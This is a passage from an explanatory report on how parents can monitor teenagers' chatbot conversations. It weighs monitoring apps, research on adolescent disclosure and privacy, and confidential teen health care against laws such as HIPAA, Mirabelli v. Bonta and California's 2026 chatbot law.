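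An Android app can read the screen if the user grants it the Accessibility permission, which is meant for tools that help people with disabilities, such as screen readers. Bark uses this permission, and Bark (2025) announced that it could monitor text chats with ChatGPT on Android phones and on its own Bark Phone. AirDroid offers keyword detection in ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI on Android.

The third way is through the child's accounts. Bark's app for children lets a child connect accounts to the monitoring service without sharing a password. BrightCanary promises in its *Parental Control* listing in Apple's app store that account logins stay on the parent's phone.

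| Method | What it can pick up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | The child's words in any app | The chatbot's replies, and anything the child says aloud |
| Screen reading | Both sides of the conversation | Chats on another device |
| Account access | Whatever the account has saved | Deleted chats, and accounts the parent doesn't know about |

A monitoring keyboard can show a parent what a child types to a chatbot, such as a question about how to climb onto the roof, but not the chatbot's answer. A parent who also wants to check the answers needs another method.

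All of this information comes from the companies that sell the apps, so it is evidence of what they offer. The companies give no figures for how often the apps miss cases or raise false alarms in chatbot conversations.

### Why the chatbot's own limits don't hold

Suppose Tom has linked his ChatGPT account to his father's. OpenAI won't show his father any messages, even after an alert. But if his father installs a monitoring keyboard on Tom's phone, it may send him a summary of Tom's conversation about being gay. OpenAI has no obvious way of knowing about the keyboard, so it can't warn Tom.

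A monitoring app can also expose topics that the chatbot's maker keeps private from parents, because the maker can hide a subject only on its own screens. The sign that UK guidance recommends to tell children they are being monitored would not appear either, unless the monitoring app showed its own. Even if OpenAI's description of its parental controls were accurate, Tom could read it and still be wrong about what his father could see.

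A monitoring app can itself limit what parents see. Bark says in *Parental controls reimagined* that it doesn't give parents "unfettered access" and only alerts them to potentially concerning situations. Parents who want to see more can choose another app, so the visibility a chatbot maker sets is only a default. That default still matters because many parents will never install a monitoring app.

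### An app called "WiFi Service"

Some monitoring apps are hidden from the child. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025), in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, compared 20 parental control apps from the Google Play Store with 20 sideloaded apps, which parents have to download from the maker's website. They ran each app for about half an hour while imitating ordinary phone use, and examined its code, privacy policy and the data it sent.

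| | 20 sideloaded apps | 20 Google Play apps |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised their name | 17 | 0 |
| Used the Accessibility permission | 20 | 14 |
| Had a privacy policy that covered the app | 10 | 19 |
| Sent data without standard encryption | 3 | 0 |
| Average number of trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The disguised apps had names such as "Settings" or "WiFi Service", so a child looking through the phone would take them for part of the system. Google bans such disguises in its store, and 17 of the store's apps had a safeguard such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was active. Bark was one of the three sideloaded apps that kept their own name.

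Several sideloaded apps did more than read messages. Hoverwatch took a picture with the front camera every time someone unlocked the phone. Others let the parent switch on the microphone or record every keystroke. Twelve advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder, which are for adults, so some of their customers are probably watching a partner. Eight of the 20 were on a list of known stalkerware (software for spying on someone in secret).

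These apps can also make a child's phone less safe. Makers of 17 of the sideloaded apps told parents to turn off Google Play Protect, the Android feature that scans for harmful software, because it might block the app. Kidlogger and TheOneSpy sent sensitive data unencrypted. A breach at mSpy in May 2024 exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses. When a child's chatbot messages pass through one of these companies, their privacy depends on that company's security as well as the chatbot maker's.

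Children have little control over the data these companies keep. Maier and colleagues found that none of the sideloaded apps' policies gave the monitored person a way to see or delete it, even after turning 18. After Tom leaves home, his messages from age 15 could still be in an account that only his father controls.

The store's apps also had privacy problems, since they contained more than twice as many trackers. The researchers tested Android apps in 2024 but didn't test how well any of them captured chatbot conversations. The results are still a good reason to avoid apps that hide from the child, because the ones tested were also worse at protecting the child's data.

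### What Swedish 14-year-olds told their parents

Even with a well-made app, a parent has to consider whether the child will tell them less. Most research on this question began before chatbots, with a dispute about what "monitoring" means.

Until 2000, psychologists widely believed that teenagers got into less trouble if their parents monitored them. But as Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, nearly all the studies behind this belief had measured how much parents knew, not what they did to find out. These studies would have counted a mother as monitoring her son closely if he told her everything at dinner.

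Two psychologists, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, measured the sources of parents' knowledge separately in two studies of Swedish 14-year-olds, one of which covered 1,186 teenagers and their parents. The table paraphrases three questions from their questionnaire, as quoted in *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) and *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*.

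| What they measured | A typical question to the teenager |
|---|---|
| Parents' knowledge | Do your parents know what you do during your free time? |
| Disclosure | Do you like telling your parents about your evenings out? |
| Asking | How often do your parents ask you what happened during your free time? |

They also asked about control, meaning rules that require teenagers to say where they are going and with whom.

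Teenagers' disclosure predicted parents' knowledge more strongly than parents' questions or rules did. It also explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and how well the teenager was doing. Rules were linked to good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for how controlled the teenager felt.

Later findings are broadly similar. Liu and colleagues combined 32 of these later studies, covering young people aged 10 to 18, and found that children's disclosure predicted parents' knowledge better than any parental behavior except warmth. Warmth probably predicts knowledge partly because children tell more to parents who respond kindly.

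### Was the disclosure voluntary?

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, point out a flaw in the original measure. Stattin and Kerr described disclosure as voluntary, but only one of their questions asked whether the teenager was willing. A girl who tells her father about her evening because he insists would also have scored highly, so parents' rules may explain some of what was credited to disclosure.

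The measures of disclosure and parental knowledge also overlap. A teenager who says "I tell my parents a lot" will almost automatically say that their parents know a lot. This makes disclosure look like a strong predictor of parental knowledge, especially when the same person answers both questions.

Aks and colleagues accept that most of what parents know comes from children's disclosure, but argue that monitoring could protect a child even if the parents learn nothing. A teenager who knows her parents can check her location may stay away from a party even if they never open the app. In the three studies that tested this, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6–34% of the link between monitoring and outcomes such as substance use and delinquency. Only one of the three measured monitoring first, knowledge later and outcomes last, and its figures were 15% and 34%.

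A monitoring app can deter a child only if the child knows about it, which is a valid reason to tell the child. That reason applies less well to chatbots. Parents get what they want if monitoring keeps a teenager away from a party with drugs, but a teenager who is deterred from typing that he has thought about cutting himself again is no safer, and he has lost a chance to be told to get help.

Monitoring apps also differ from anything Stattin and Kerr studied. Parents who ask questions or set rules need their teenager to cooperate, but parents who use a keyboard that copies every word don't. The Swedish research therefore doesn't show that parents learn little from apps. The better question is whether using them leads children to tell their parents less.

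### Parents who pried and knew less

The best-known study of this is *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), by Skyler Hawk and colleagues. They followed 497 Dutch adolescents, who were about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy, both parents reported knowing less about them a year later. The teenagers' increased secrecy helped explain the result for mothers but not for fathers.

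If the same happens with chatbots, Tom's father could read every message for a month and end up knowing less about him. Tom might switch to a friend's phone, write only about school, or stop complaining about his father at dinner, where his father could have answered.

This feeling also appears outside Dutch families. In *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023) cite growing evidence that young people in China also react defensively when parents seem to invade their privacy, despite a tradition of treating privacy as something that belongs to the whole family.

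Hawk and colleagues measured children's feelings of invasion, which parents can cause in many ways. A boy may feel invaded because his mother asks too many questions, or feel nothing because he doesn't know that she reads his messages.

### Does prying cause secrecy, or do both come from trouble?

A teenager who drinks may hide it, and worried parents may monitor him more closely. Monitoring and secrecy would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The monitored teenagers would look more troubled, and a researcher might wrongly blame the monitoring.

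The opposite bias is also possible, because some parents supervise their children less when problems arise. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study of teenagers aged 13 to 16, in which parents relaxed their control as the teenagers became more delinquent and told them less. If that is common, the least supervised teenagers will include many who are already in trouble, and monitoring will look more protective than it is.

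One way to deal with this is to compare each teenager with himself. The scores below are invented.

| | A calmer month | A nosier month |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Prying 2, secrets 3 | Prying 3, secrets 2 |
| Ben | Prying 7, secrets 9 | Prying 8, secrets 8 |

Anna and Ben each kept fewer secrets in the month when their parents pried more. But Ben's parents pry more than Anna's, and he keeps more secrets than she does, so a researcher who compared the two teenagers would conclude that prying and secrecy go together. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

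Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues found the same pattern in real families in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*. They surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents, with an average age of nearly 14, three times, three months apart. The teenagers rated statements about their parents, such as "butt into my private matters".

The researchers first used the older kind of analysis, which mixes differences between families with changes within them. Like Hawk and colleagues, they found that prying predicted slightly more secrecy later, with a standardised effect of 0.11. They then separated the two and found that prying and secrecy were strongly correlated between families, at 0.65. But when teenagers reported more prying than usual, their secrecy was not higher three months later. The estimate was negative, though not statistically significant. When teenagers kept more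 secrets than usual, they later reported less prying.

This weakens the claim that prying makes teenagers secretive. Much of the link in earlier studies may come from lasting differences between families, such as a tense relationship that leads to both prying and secrecy. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that secrecy may even help teenagers get their parents to give them room.

These results don't show that prying is harmless, however. A boy who finds his father reading his phone may start hiding things that evening but have calmed down three months later, and surveys at that interval would miss the change. The analysis also controls only for traits that stay the same in each teenager. If a girl becomes depressed in November, she may withdraw just as her parents start to check on her, and comparing her with herself in October won't show whether the depression or the checking made her withdraw.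 About a quarter of the teenagers missed each of the later surveys.

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who gets monitored. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe one in which American teenagers read about invented parents who used moderate or high levels of control. The teenagers thought highly controlling parents were intrusive and cared less about their child, especially if the control concerned personal matters. The researchers had written the stories, so the teenagers' own troubles couldn't have caused the difference. But teenagers may react differently to a controlling parent in a story than to one they live with.

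A company like Bark could run a better test. It could take 1,000 families who had just signed up, give half of them the app immediately and the other half after three months, and have researchers ask the teenagers every week what they had told their parents. The families would be similar to begin with, so any difference in how much the two groups of teenagers told their parents would probably be due to the app.

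### What changes with age

*Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (2026) combines 571 studies with about two million participants. Young people whose parents monitored them more used substances slightly less (correlation −0.16). The link was strongest in mid-adolescence. It was also stronger in studies that measured how much parents knew or how much the child told them, and weakest in those that measured how much parents asked.

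A correlation of that size accounts for less than 3% of the differences in substance use. Studies that followed young people over time found a weaker link of −0.08 in each direction. More monitoring predicted less substance use later, and more substance use predicted less monitoring later. The second finding fits the Dutch parents who reduced their monitoring.

Parents of a 15-year-old therefore have some reason to stay involved, but the result is little help in deciding whether to read his messages. Setting a curfew and installing a hidden keyboard both count as monitoring, though Tom would care which one his father did.

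Other studies suggest that the drawbacks of monitoring grow with age. *Mind Your Own Business!*, by Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues, followed 309 adolescents and their parents and found that perceived invasions of privacy provoked conflict in later adolescence. *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* found that restrictions curbed phone use best at ages 10 to 12. At 15 to 18, teenagers are more likely to resist control and better at avoiding detection. An older teenager may therefore resent a monitoring app more, and the app may record less of what they do.

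### Open checks and secret ones

Parents can check on a child openly or in secret, and most of the research doesn't separate the two. Liu and colleagues compared the effects of asking, rules, warmth, psychological control (such as making a child feel guilty) and disclosure, but had no category for secret checks.

*"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy* treats secret checking as a separate behaviour. In three studies of parents and adolescents, snooping differed from asking and rule-setting in how often parents did it and in its links to feelings of invasion and problems between parent and child. Snooping may uncover things a teenager would never admit, but it violates a strong expectation of privacy.

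Teenagers accept a good deal of monitoring when they know about it. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents for *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (2026). Almost every parent tracked something, and about two-thirds tracked their child's location. Most teenagers accepted parents checking their grades and bank account, but about a quarter said location tracking was not okay. Parents who tracked more tended to be more overprotective, but their children were not consistently more anxious or depressed.

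These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from a single survey that didn't ask about phone use. The researchers suspect that teenagers consider their phones more private than their grades. A father who sees that his son is at the library learns much less than one who reads what his son typed there.

Parents can also keep tracking secret by accident. In a follow-up with 271 parent-teenager pairs, 4–7% of teenagers, depending on the type of tracking, thought their parents didn't track them when the parents said they did. Some of those parents may have mentioned it once, years earlier, so a child who agreed to an app at 10 needs to be told about it again at 13.

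Parents can monitor phones openly as an ordinary household rule. In *Parental Monitoring of Early Adolescent Social Technology Use in the US*, one parent described picking up the children's phones at any time, on the understanding that "there should be nothing that we would be surprised to see". Other parents chose to watch their child's behaviour instead of looking at devices. Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) argues that consent separates collaborative oversight from controlling surveillance. This standard is hard to meet when a 12-year-old will lose her phone if she refuses, but if she knows about the monitoring, she can at least decide what to type.

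### One star from the children

Children who know about these apps often dislike them. The Digital Wellness Lab, which studies young people's use of media, summarises a 2018 analysis by Ghosh and colleagues of reviews that children and teenagers wrote of parental control apps. The reviewers gave one star in 76% of their ratings. They complained about invasions of privacy and about restrictions that blocked websites they needed for homework.

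Angry children are more likely to write a review than contented ones, so the share of monitored children who feel this way may be far below 76%. Some reviewers may also have been angry about a time limit rather than about being watched. But the homework complaint is useful whoever makes it, because it identifies a fault the company can fix.

Pamela Wisniewski, who researches teenagers' online safety, contrasts parental control with self-regulation, in which software helps teenagers notice and handle risks themselves. MOSafely, the dashboard where teenagers check their own flagged messages, is closer to self-regulation. A keyboard could work that way too. If Tom wrote about cutting himself, it could ask whether he wanted to tell someone and offer to message his aunt. It would alert his father only if the danger was immediate.

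Such a tool would suit a teenager who wants help but isn't sure how to ask. It would do little for a teenager who dismisses every prompt, and a 7-year-old would need her parents to do the regulating.

### "I was worried"

Some parents find out about a danger only because they looked. BrightCanary quotes a mother whose child has severe depression and who says the app "essentially helped us save her life". The company chose the quotation and its advertising doesn't include parents whose app missed something, but there is no reason to think she is wrong about her own child.

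Research on disclosure finds that most parents learn most things from their children, but a parent could fairly object that this is an average and offers little comfort if her own child is hiding something that could kill them. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only after his death. A parent who has to anger her child to save the child's life will read the messages, and should.

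Nancy Darling, a psychologist who studies what teenagers tell their parents, warns against snooping in Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids*. But when her older son, home from college, didn't come back one night, she looked through his phone records to find his girlfriend's number. He was angry. "It was 3 a.m. and I was worried," she said.

Both mothers already had a reason to look. One had a seriously ill child, and the other's son was missing. Their cases support looking while something is wrong, but they are weaker support for reading everything a healthy 15-year-old types in case it reveals a problem.

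If parents monitor a depressed teenager's phone, in most cases it would be better to tell her that the app is there because of her illness, and to agree with her doctor when to remove it. A teenager who knows about the app may simply use another phone, but one who discovers a hidden app can do the same, and will then have a reason to distrust the person she most needs to talk to. If a parent has already looked in secret during an emergency, the child should hear about it from them, ideally before they discuss what the parent read.

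## Confidential health care for teenagers as a model for protected topics

Doctors need 15-year-olds to tell them about sex, drugs and self-harm, but many won't if a parent will hear about it. Doctors therefore keep some subjects confidential unless there is serious danger, much as a chatbot with protected topics would.

### Ten minutes without a parent in the room

If Tom's father takes him to a doctor, she may talk to them together and then ask his father to wait outside. Before asking Tom anything private, she explains that she won't repeat what he says unless he or someone else is in serious danger. If he tells her he is gay, she keeps it to herself. If he says he cut himself last winter and is thinking about it again, she asks whether he has a plan and may decide that his parents have to know. She would normally tell him first and ask how he would like them to hear it.

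Some doctors don't explain the confidentiality rule. According to *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, young patients are often unsure what a doctor may tell their parents. In one study it cites, most patients had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

American law protects some of this privacy through rules on consent. Parents usually have to consent to a child's treatment, but states let minors consent to certain kinds of care on their own. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that minors of any age can consent to contraception in 24 states and Washington, D.C. Every state lets at least some minors consent to services for sexually transmitted infections, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *Minors' Access to STI Services*, though eight set a minimum age.

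Consent also affects who can read the medical record. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, parents can generally see their child's records. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), a letter from the agency that enforces the law, lists three exceptions:

- The minor lawfully consented to the care alone.
- A court ordered the care.
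- The parent agreed that the child and the clinician could keep it confidential.

Each exception covers only the care in question. If a 16-year-old lawfully gets treatment for an infection on her own, her clinic may be able to withhold that part of her record from her parents, but not her asthma prescriptions.

Teenagers' right to consent to their own care doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Guttmacher lists 16 states where a provider may tell parents about care for a sexually transmitted infection. KFF's *Minors’ Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services* explains that insurance can also reveal a teenager's care, because the insurer sends a summary of the services used to the policyholder, who is usually a parent. A chatbot company that protected a topic would have to check for similar leaks, such as a weekly email to parents that mentioned it.

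### What a parent loses at 13

Many hospitals let patients read their records through a website or app called a patient portal. Parents can get their own login, known as proxy access, and what they see depends on the child's age. In MaineHealth's *MyChart Proxy Access*, a parent's view narrows automatically when the child turns 12 and ends when the child turns 18.

St. Luke's University Health Network makes the change at 13. These are some of the items in its *MyChart Teen Proxy Access Feature Checklist*.

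| Part of the record | Parent of a child under 13 | Parent of a 13- to 17-year-old | The teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' notes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current health problems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Past appointments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upcoming appointments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allergies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Parents of teenagers lose access to the parts of the medical record that show what the patient said and what the doctor concluded. They can still see what they need to book a visit or warn a school about a nut allergy. But unless the hospital hides it, an upcoming appointment at a sexual health clinic could reveal as much as a clinical note.

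According to Brown University Health's *MyChart for Children and Teens*, a parent who gained full access when the child was 13 to 15 goes back to limited access when the child turns 16, and can regain full access only if the patient, parent and clinician discuss it and agree again. A parent's access to chatbot transcripts could lapse in the same way, so that an agreement made with a 13-year-old doesn't still bind her at 17.

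A little evidence supports a second step. *Views, Use, and Experiences of Web-Based Access to Pediatric Electronic Health Records*, a review, cites a Canadian study in which 12- to 15-year-olds were more open to sharing their notes with parents than 16- to 19-year-olds were. A smaller American study found a similar but not statistically significant tendency.

### Do teenagers say more when a doctor promises privacy?

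In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues published a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. Each pupil listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagined being the patient. In one version the doctor promised complete confidentiality, in another she promised it with exceptions for danger, and in the third she didn't mention confidentiality.

| What the doctor promised | Pupils willing to return for another visit |
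|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

With either promise of confidentiality, 47% of pupils were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% without one. The effect was modest, and more than half of those given a promise would still have held something back.

The middle row matters most for chatbots, because a company that sends safety alerts can't honestly promise complete confidentiality. Exceptions to confidentiality eliminate about half the gain in willingness to return, which is a reason to keep them few and clear. The company should still disclose them, because a teenager who discovers one through an alert may not confide in anyone again.

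*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) reports a survey of girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. In spring 1999, 1,118 girls were approached and 85% took part. They were asked what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. According to a summary by the Feminist Majority Foundation, 59% said they would stop using all sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay testing or treatment for infections, but 99% would continue having sex.

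The 59% includes girls who would have given up only one service, and people don't always do what they predict. The sample also left out girls who had already stayed away because they were afraid a parent would find out.

A later survey suggests that parental notification would matter less to many girls. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. About 60% said their parents already knew they were using the clinic. Most said that if clinics had to notify their parents, they would keep using the clinic or switch to nonprescription contraceptives, such as condoms. About 1% said their only reaction would be to stop having sex.

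A protected topic changes little for families who already talk, but it matters to teenagers who would otherwise not ask. A teenager who avoids a clinic may go without treatment, whereas one who avoids a monitored chatbot can quickly open another, which may give worse advice and have no alerts.

### Parents using their teenager's login

A restricted view protects a teenager only if parents use it. Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, studied 3,429 portal accounts belonging to patients aged 13 to 18 at three American children's hospitals. Their program searched 25,642 messages for signs that a guardian had written them, such as "my son" or a guardian's signature, and flagged any account with at least one such message.

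At Rady Children's Hospital in San Diego, the program flagged 53% of accounts. Doctors read the messages from a sample of 200 and found that the program caught 81% of the accounts guardians had used and correctly cleared 97% of the rest. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate of accounts used by guardians to 64%. The same correction gave 70% and 76% at the other two hospitals.

The share of accounts that the program flagged fell with age, from about six in ten at 13 to between four and five in ten at 17. The program could not detect parents who read without writing, so the true figures could be higher. But the researchers counted only accounts with at least one sent message, and many teenagers rarely use a portal.

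Some of these parents may have been snooping, but Ip and colleagues also suggest innocent reasons. Staff may have given parents the wrong login, or teenagers may have shared theirs willingly. At each hospital, no more than a tenth of the teenagers' accounts had a proxy account attached, so many parents may not have known they could have their own. A chatbot company could give parents less reason to ask for a password by making the parent's view useful and easy to set up.

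In a smaller sample, teenagers were much less likely to write to their doctors about subjects such as contraception or mental health if a guardian had used their account. They may have held back because a parent could read the messages. But teenagers with something private to discuss may also guard their passwords more carefully. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

### The case for telling parents

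Ip and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,000 parents in which most wanted access to their teenager's records, even though they believed access would make teenagers tell doctors less. A parent could still reasonably prefer an incomplete record to none. A doctor sees a patient for 20 minutes, while the patient's parents know the family history and will be with her if she gets worse overnight.

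The HIPAA Journal's *Parents Sue Minnesota Hospital to Enforce HIPAA Right of Access* describes the strong complaint of Shaun and Katherine Johnson, whose daughter has a rare chromosomal condition that requires lifelong heart monitoring. When she turned 12, Fairview Health Services reduced their access to her patient portal. To regain full access, they had to let staff interview her alone, and she had to agree. They refused. The response to their formal request for her records took three weeks and left out details they needed, and they have sued.

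Minnesota law lets minors control records about pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections, abuse and substance use, none of which relate to the girl's heart. Fairview offers parents a partial view that leaves out those subjects, but the Johnsons say the information isn't timely or complete enough. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by hiding a whole conversation about diabetes from parents because one message mentioned sex.

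Governments are also pushing hospitals to show parents more. The HHS letter made parents' access an enforcement priority, but the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* points out that it didn't change the law. Texas has sued Epic, which makes the MyChart portal, alleging that its software removes parents' access by default, according to BakerHostetler's *Minor Records, Major Problems*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Texas AG sues Epic* reports Epic's reply that doctors and health systems make those decisions.

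Some states have restricted minors' ability to consent to their own care. In 2024 Idaho began requiring a parent's consent for nearly all care outside an emergency, and parents can sue providers who break the law (NWPB's *Health care professionals say Idaho law leaves gaps in care for minors*). More than 1,500 children aged 5 to 17 contacted the state's suicide hotline in the law's first year, and mental health advocates say the law limits the care that staff can legally give them (Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s parental consent law impedes 988 suicide crisis hotline access* (2025)).

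Alabama made a milder change in October 2025, when it raised the general age of medical consent from 14 to 16. The legislature wanted to strengthen parents' rights but kept much of the usual list of protected topics. USA Health's *Medical consent age changes from 14 to 16 in Alabama* (2025) lists exceptions that include emergencies, pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections and substance use.

### Where *Mirabelli v. Bonta* stands

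The most prominent dispute over parents' right to know concerns gender identity at school. California's policies required staff to get a pupil's consent before telling parents that the pupil was identifying as a different gender. One couple in the lawsuit over these policies, whom the court calls the Poes, weren't told that their daughter had begun living as a boy at school in seventh grade. They found out from a doctor after she attempted suicide the following year.

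On 2 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* restored, for parents who object, a lower court's order against California's policies of withholding information from parents. It held that parents probably have a right not to be shut out of decisions about their child's mental health, but added that California could still withhold the information from parents who would abuse their child.

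The ruling is preliminary. Justice Barrett, who agreed with it, stressed the word "likely" in the court's reasoning. Justice Kagan objected that the court had acted without full briefing or oral argument, though she accepted that California might have gone too far.

Several things have happened since.

- On 20 April the Supreme Court declined to hear *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee*. That left in place a ruling for a Massachusetts school with a similar policy, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026).
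- In June the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Mirabelli* to block parts of a related California law for the parents who had sued over it, McClallen (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking CA Law Hiding Kids' Gender Identity*, reported.
- In September California's appeal in *Mirabelli* was still before the Ninth Circuit, according to Wickham (2026), in *Coalition urges 9th Circuit to uphold parental rights*.
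- That month a judge allowed a Californian school district to tell parents who ask, but continued to block its policy of notifying parents automatically (LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student’s gender identity* (2026)).

The order against California's policies therefore remains in force for parents who object, but the courts haven't settled the question nationally.

*Mirabelli* doesn't give Tom's father a right to read Tom's chats, because the constitutional rights in the case limit governments rather than private companies. The ruling would matter more if a state required chatbot companies to hide certain topics from parents, or if a public school supplied the chatbot.

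Companies should still answer the parents' argument. The Poes complained partly that the school withheld information without telling them it was doing so. A company could avoid this by listing its protected topics when a parent links an account and asking the parent to agree, as parents sometimes do with a doctor. Parents who refuse could choose another product. Some teenagers would lose privacy as a result, often those who need it most, but a parent determined to read everything can already install a monitoring app.

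### When a parent is the danger

Under HIPAA, a clinician can refuse to recognize a parent as the child's representative if she reasonably believes that the parent has abused the child or that giving the parent access could endanger the child. According to the HHS letter, she must make that judgement for each individual patient. Doctors in the United States must also report suspected abuse to the authorities. They may bring in a safe relative, and they don't leave the child alone.

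Deciding which parents are dangerous is hard. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, notes that *Mirabelli* leaves open whether a child's own fear is enough or whether a state needs some more objective standard. A chatbot company faces the same problem with less information. Teenagers would soon learn to type "my dad will kill me" if it always cancelled an alert. But if the alert always went out anyway, a girl like the hypothetical Amara, whose father is violent, could be in more danger than before. Her claim should change who handles the case, but it should not end the response.

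Washington state shelters that take in runaways normally contact the child's parents, but when there is a compelling reason not to, they call the state's child welfare agency. The agency must then try to notify the parents and offer help with reconciliation. In 2023 the state made seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care one of those reasons. Parents challenged the change, and the Supreme Court is due to consider on 7 December whether they can sue at all, according to *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question* (Gooding, 2026). The state warns that a broad ruling for the parents could open its older minor-consent laws to challenge.

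Washington says shelters have called the agency more than 185 times for other reasons and never for the newly added one. Whatever the court decides about that addition, the basic arrangement is useful because a trained person decides how and when to tell the parents.

A chatbot company could follow a similar order when a teenager says that a parent is dangerous.

1. Hold the ordinary alert and have a trained reviewer read the conversation within minutes.
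2. Offer to connect the teenager to a crisis counsellor or child abuse hotline, where a person can ask what the chatbot can't judge.
3. Contact another adult, if the teenager named one in advance and that adult agreed.
4. If the danger is serious, report it to child protection, or to emergency services if it is immediate.

The fourth step requires a name and a location, which the company may not have. It can also bring the police to a house where the father answers the door. The company should tell the police that he may be a threat, so that they speak to the girl alone.

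### What a chatbot company lacks

The comparison with medicine has limits, and most of them count against the company.

| | Clinician | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the danger | A trained person who can ask questions and see the patient | Software, and perhaps a reviewer who reads part of the chat |
| What they know | The patient's age, history and address | Often an unverified birth date and an email address |
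| If they suspect abuse | Must report it | Generally has no such duty |
| If they break a confidence | Can lose their licence | May have broken only their own policy, which they can rewrite |

A doctor who keeps a teenager's secret from a parent is still a responsible adult who knows it and can follow up, but when a chatbot company keeps the same secret, there may be no adult who knows. Medical confidentiality therefore doesn't justify leaving a teenager alone with a chatbot for months of conversations about depression. A chatbot company that goes bankrupt might also try to sell what teenagers told its "therapists".

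For simple questions, a library may be a better comparison than a clinic. A 15-year-old can read a library book about being gay without a clinician's supervision, and his parents don't get a list of the pages he opened. A chatbot can likewise answer the same question without telling his parents, if its answer is as reliable as the book. If he describes a danger to himself, he needs the help a clinic provides, and the company has to bring in a person who can provide it.

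### A 14-year-old asks about the pill

Suppose Leah, who is 14, asks a chatbot how the contraceptive pill works and whether she can get it without her mother knowing. Neither question calls for an alert to her parents. A library book could answer the first. The answer to the second depends on where she lives, so the chatbot should ask which state she is in or send her to a clinic that knows the rules.

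A doctor would answer too, but she would also ask how old Leah's boyfriend is, whether he is pressuring her, and whether there is an adult she can talk to. Confidentiality protects Leah partly because it gives the doctor a chance to ask these questions. If a company hides conversations about contraception from parents but programs its chatbot to answer only the literal question, Leah gets privacy without that protection. The chatbot could first explain what would make the company contact someone, then ask one or two of the same questions.

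What should happen next depends on her answer.

| What Leah says | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| He is 15 and in her class | Keep the conversation private, and encourage her to see a clinic |
| He is 17 and gets angry when she says no | Have a reviewer read the conversation that day, and offer her a hotline |
| He is 24 and has told her to keep it secret | Alert her mother, and report it to the police or child protection |
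| He is 24 and is her mother's boyfriend | Report it to child protection, and let them decide how to approach her mother |

In the third case, Leah may say that she loves him and nothing is wrong. A doctor would still act, because a 24-year-old can't lawfully have sex with a 14-year-old anywhere in the United States, and a demand for secrecy is a common sign of grooming. Doctors usually tell the teenager before the parent out of respect, but doing so here would also give Leah time to warn him. The reviewer might reasonably tell Leah and her mother at the same time.

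The company should alert Leah's mother that an adult may be exploiting her daughter, ask her not to confront him or delete any messages, and give her a number to call. The alert doesn't need to mention the pill or include Leah's questions, because her mother can protect her without reading them. Her mother will probably still guess that sex is involved, so the company can't keep the subject of Monday's conversation entirely private.

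## California's 2026 chatbot law and its duty to tell parents

Chatbot companies have mostly decided for themselves when to tell a parent that a child is in danger. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which makes part of that decision for them. The law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, protects everyone under 18, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The legislators who wrote it announced that companies would have to tell a parent about an imminent threat of self-harm, but the final text lets a company connect the child to a crisis line instead.

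### From a veto to a signature

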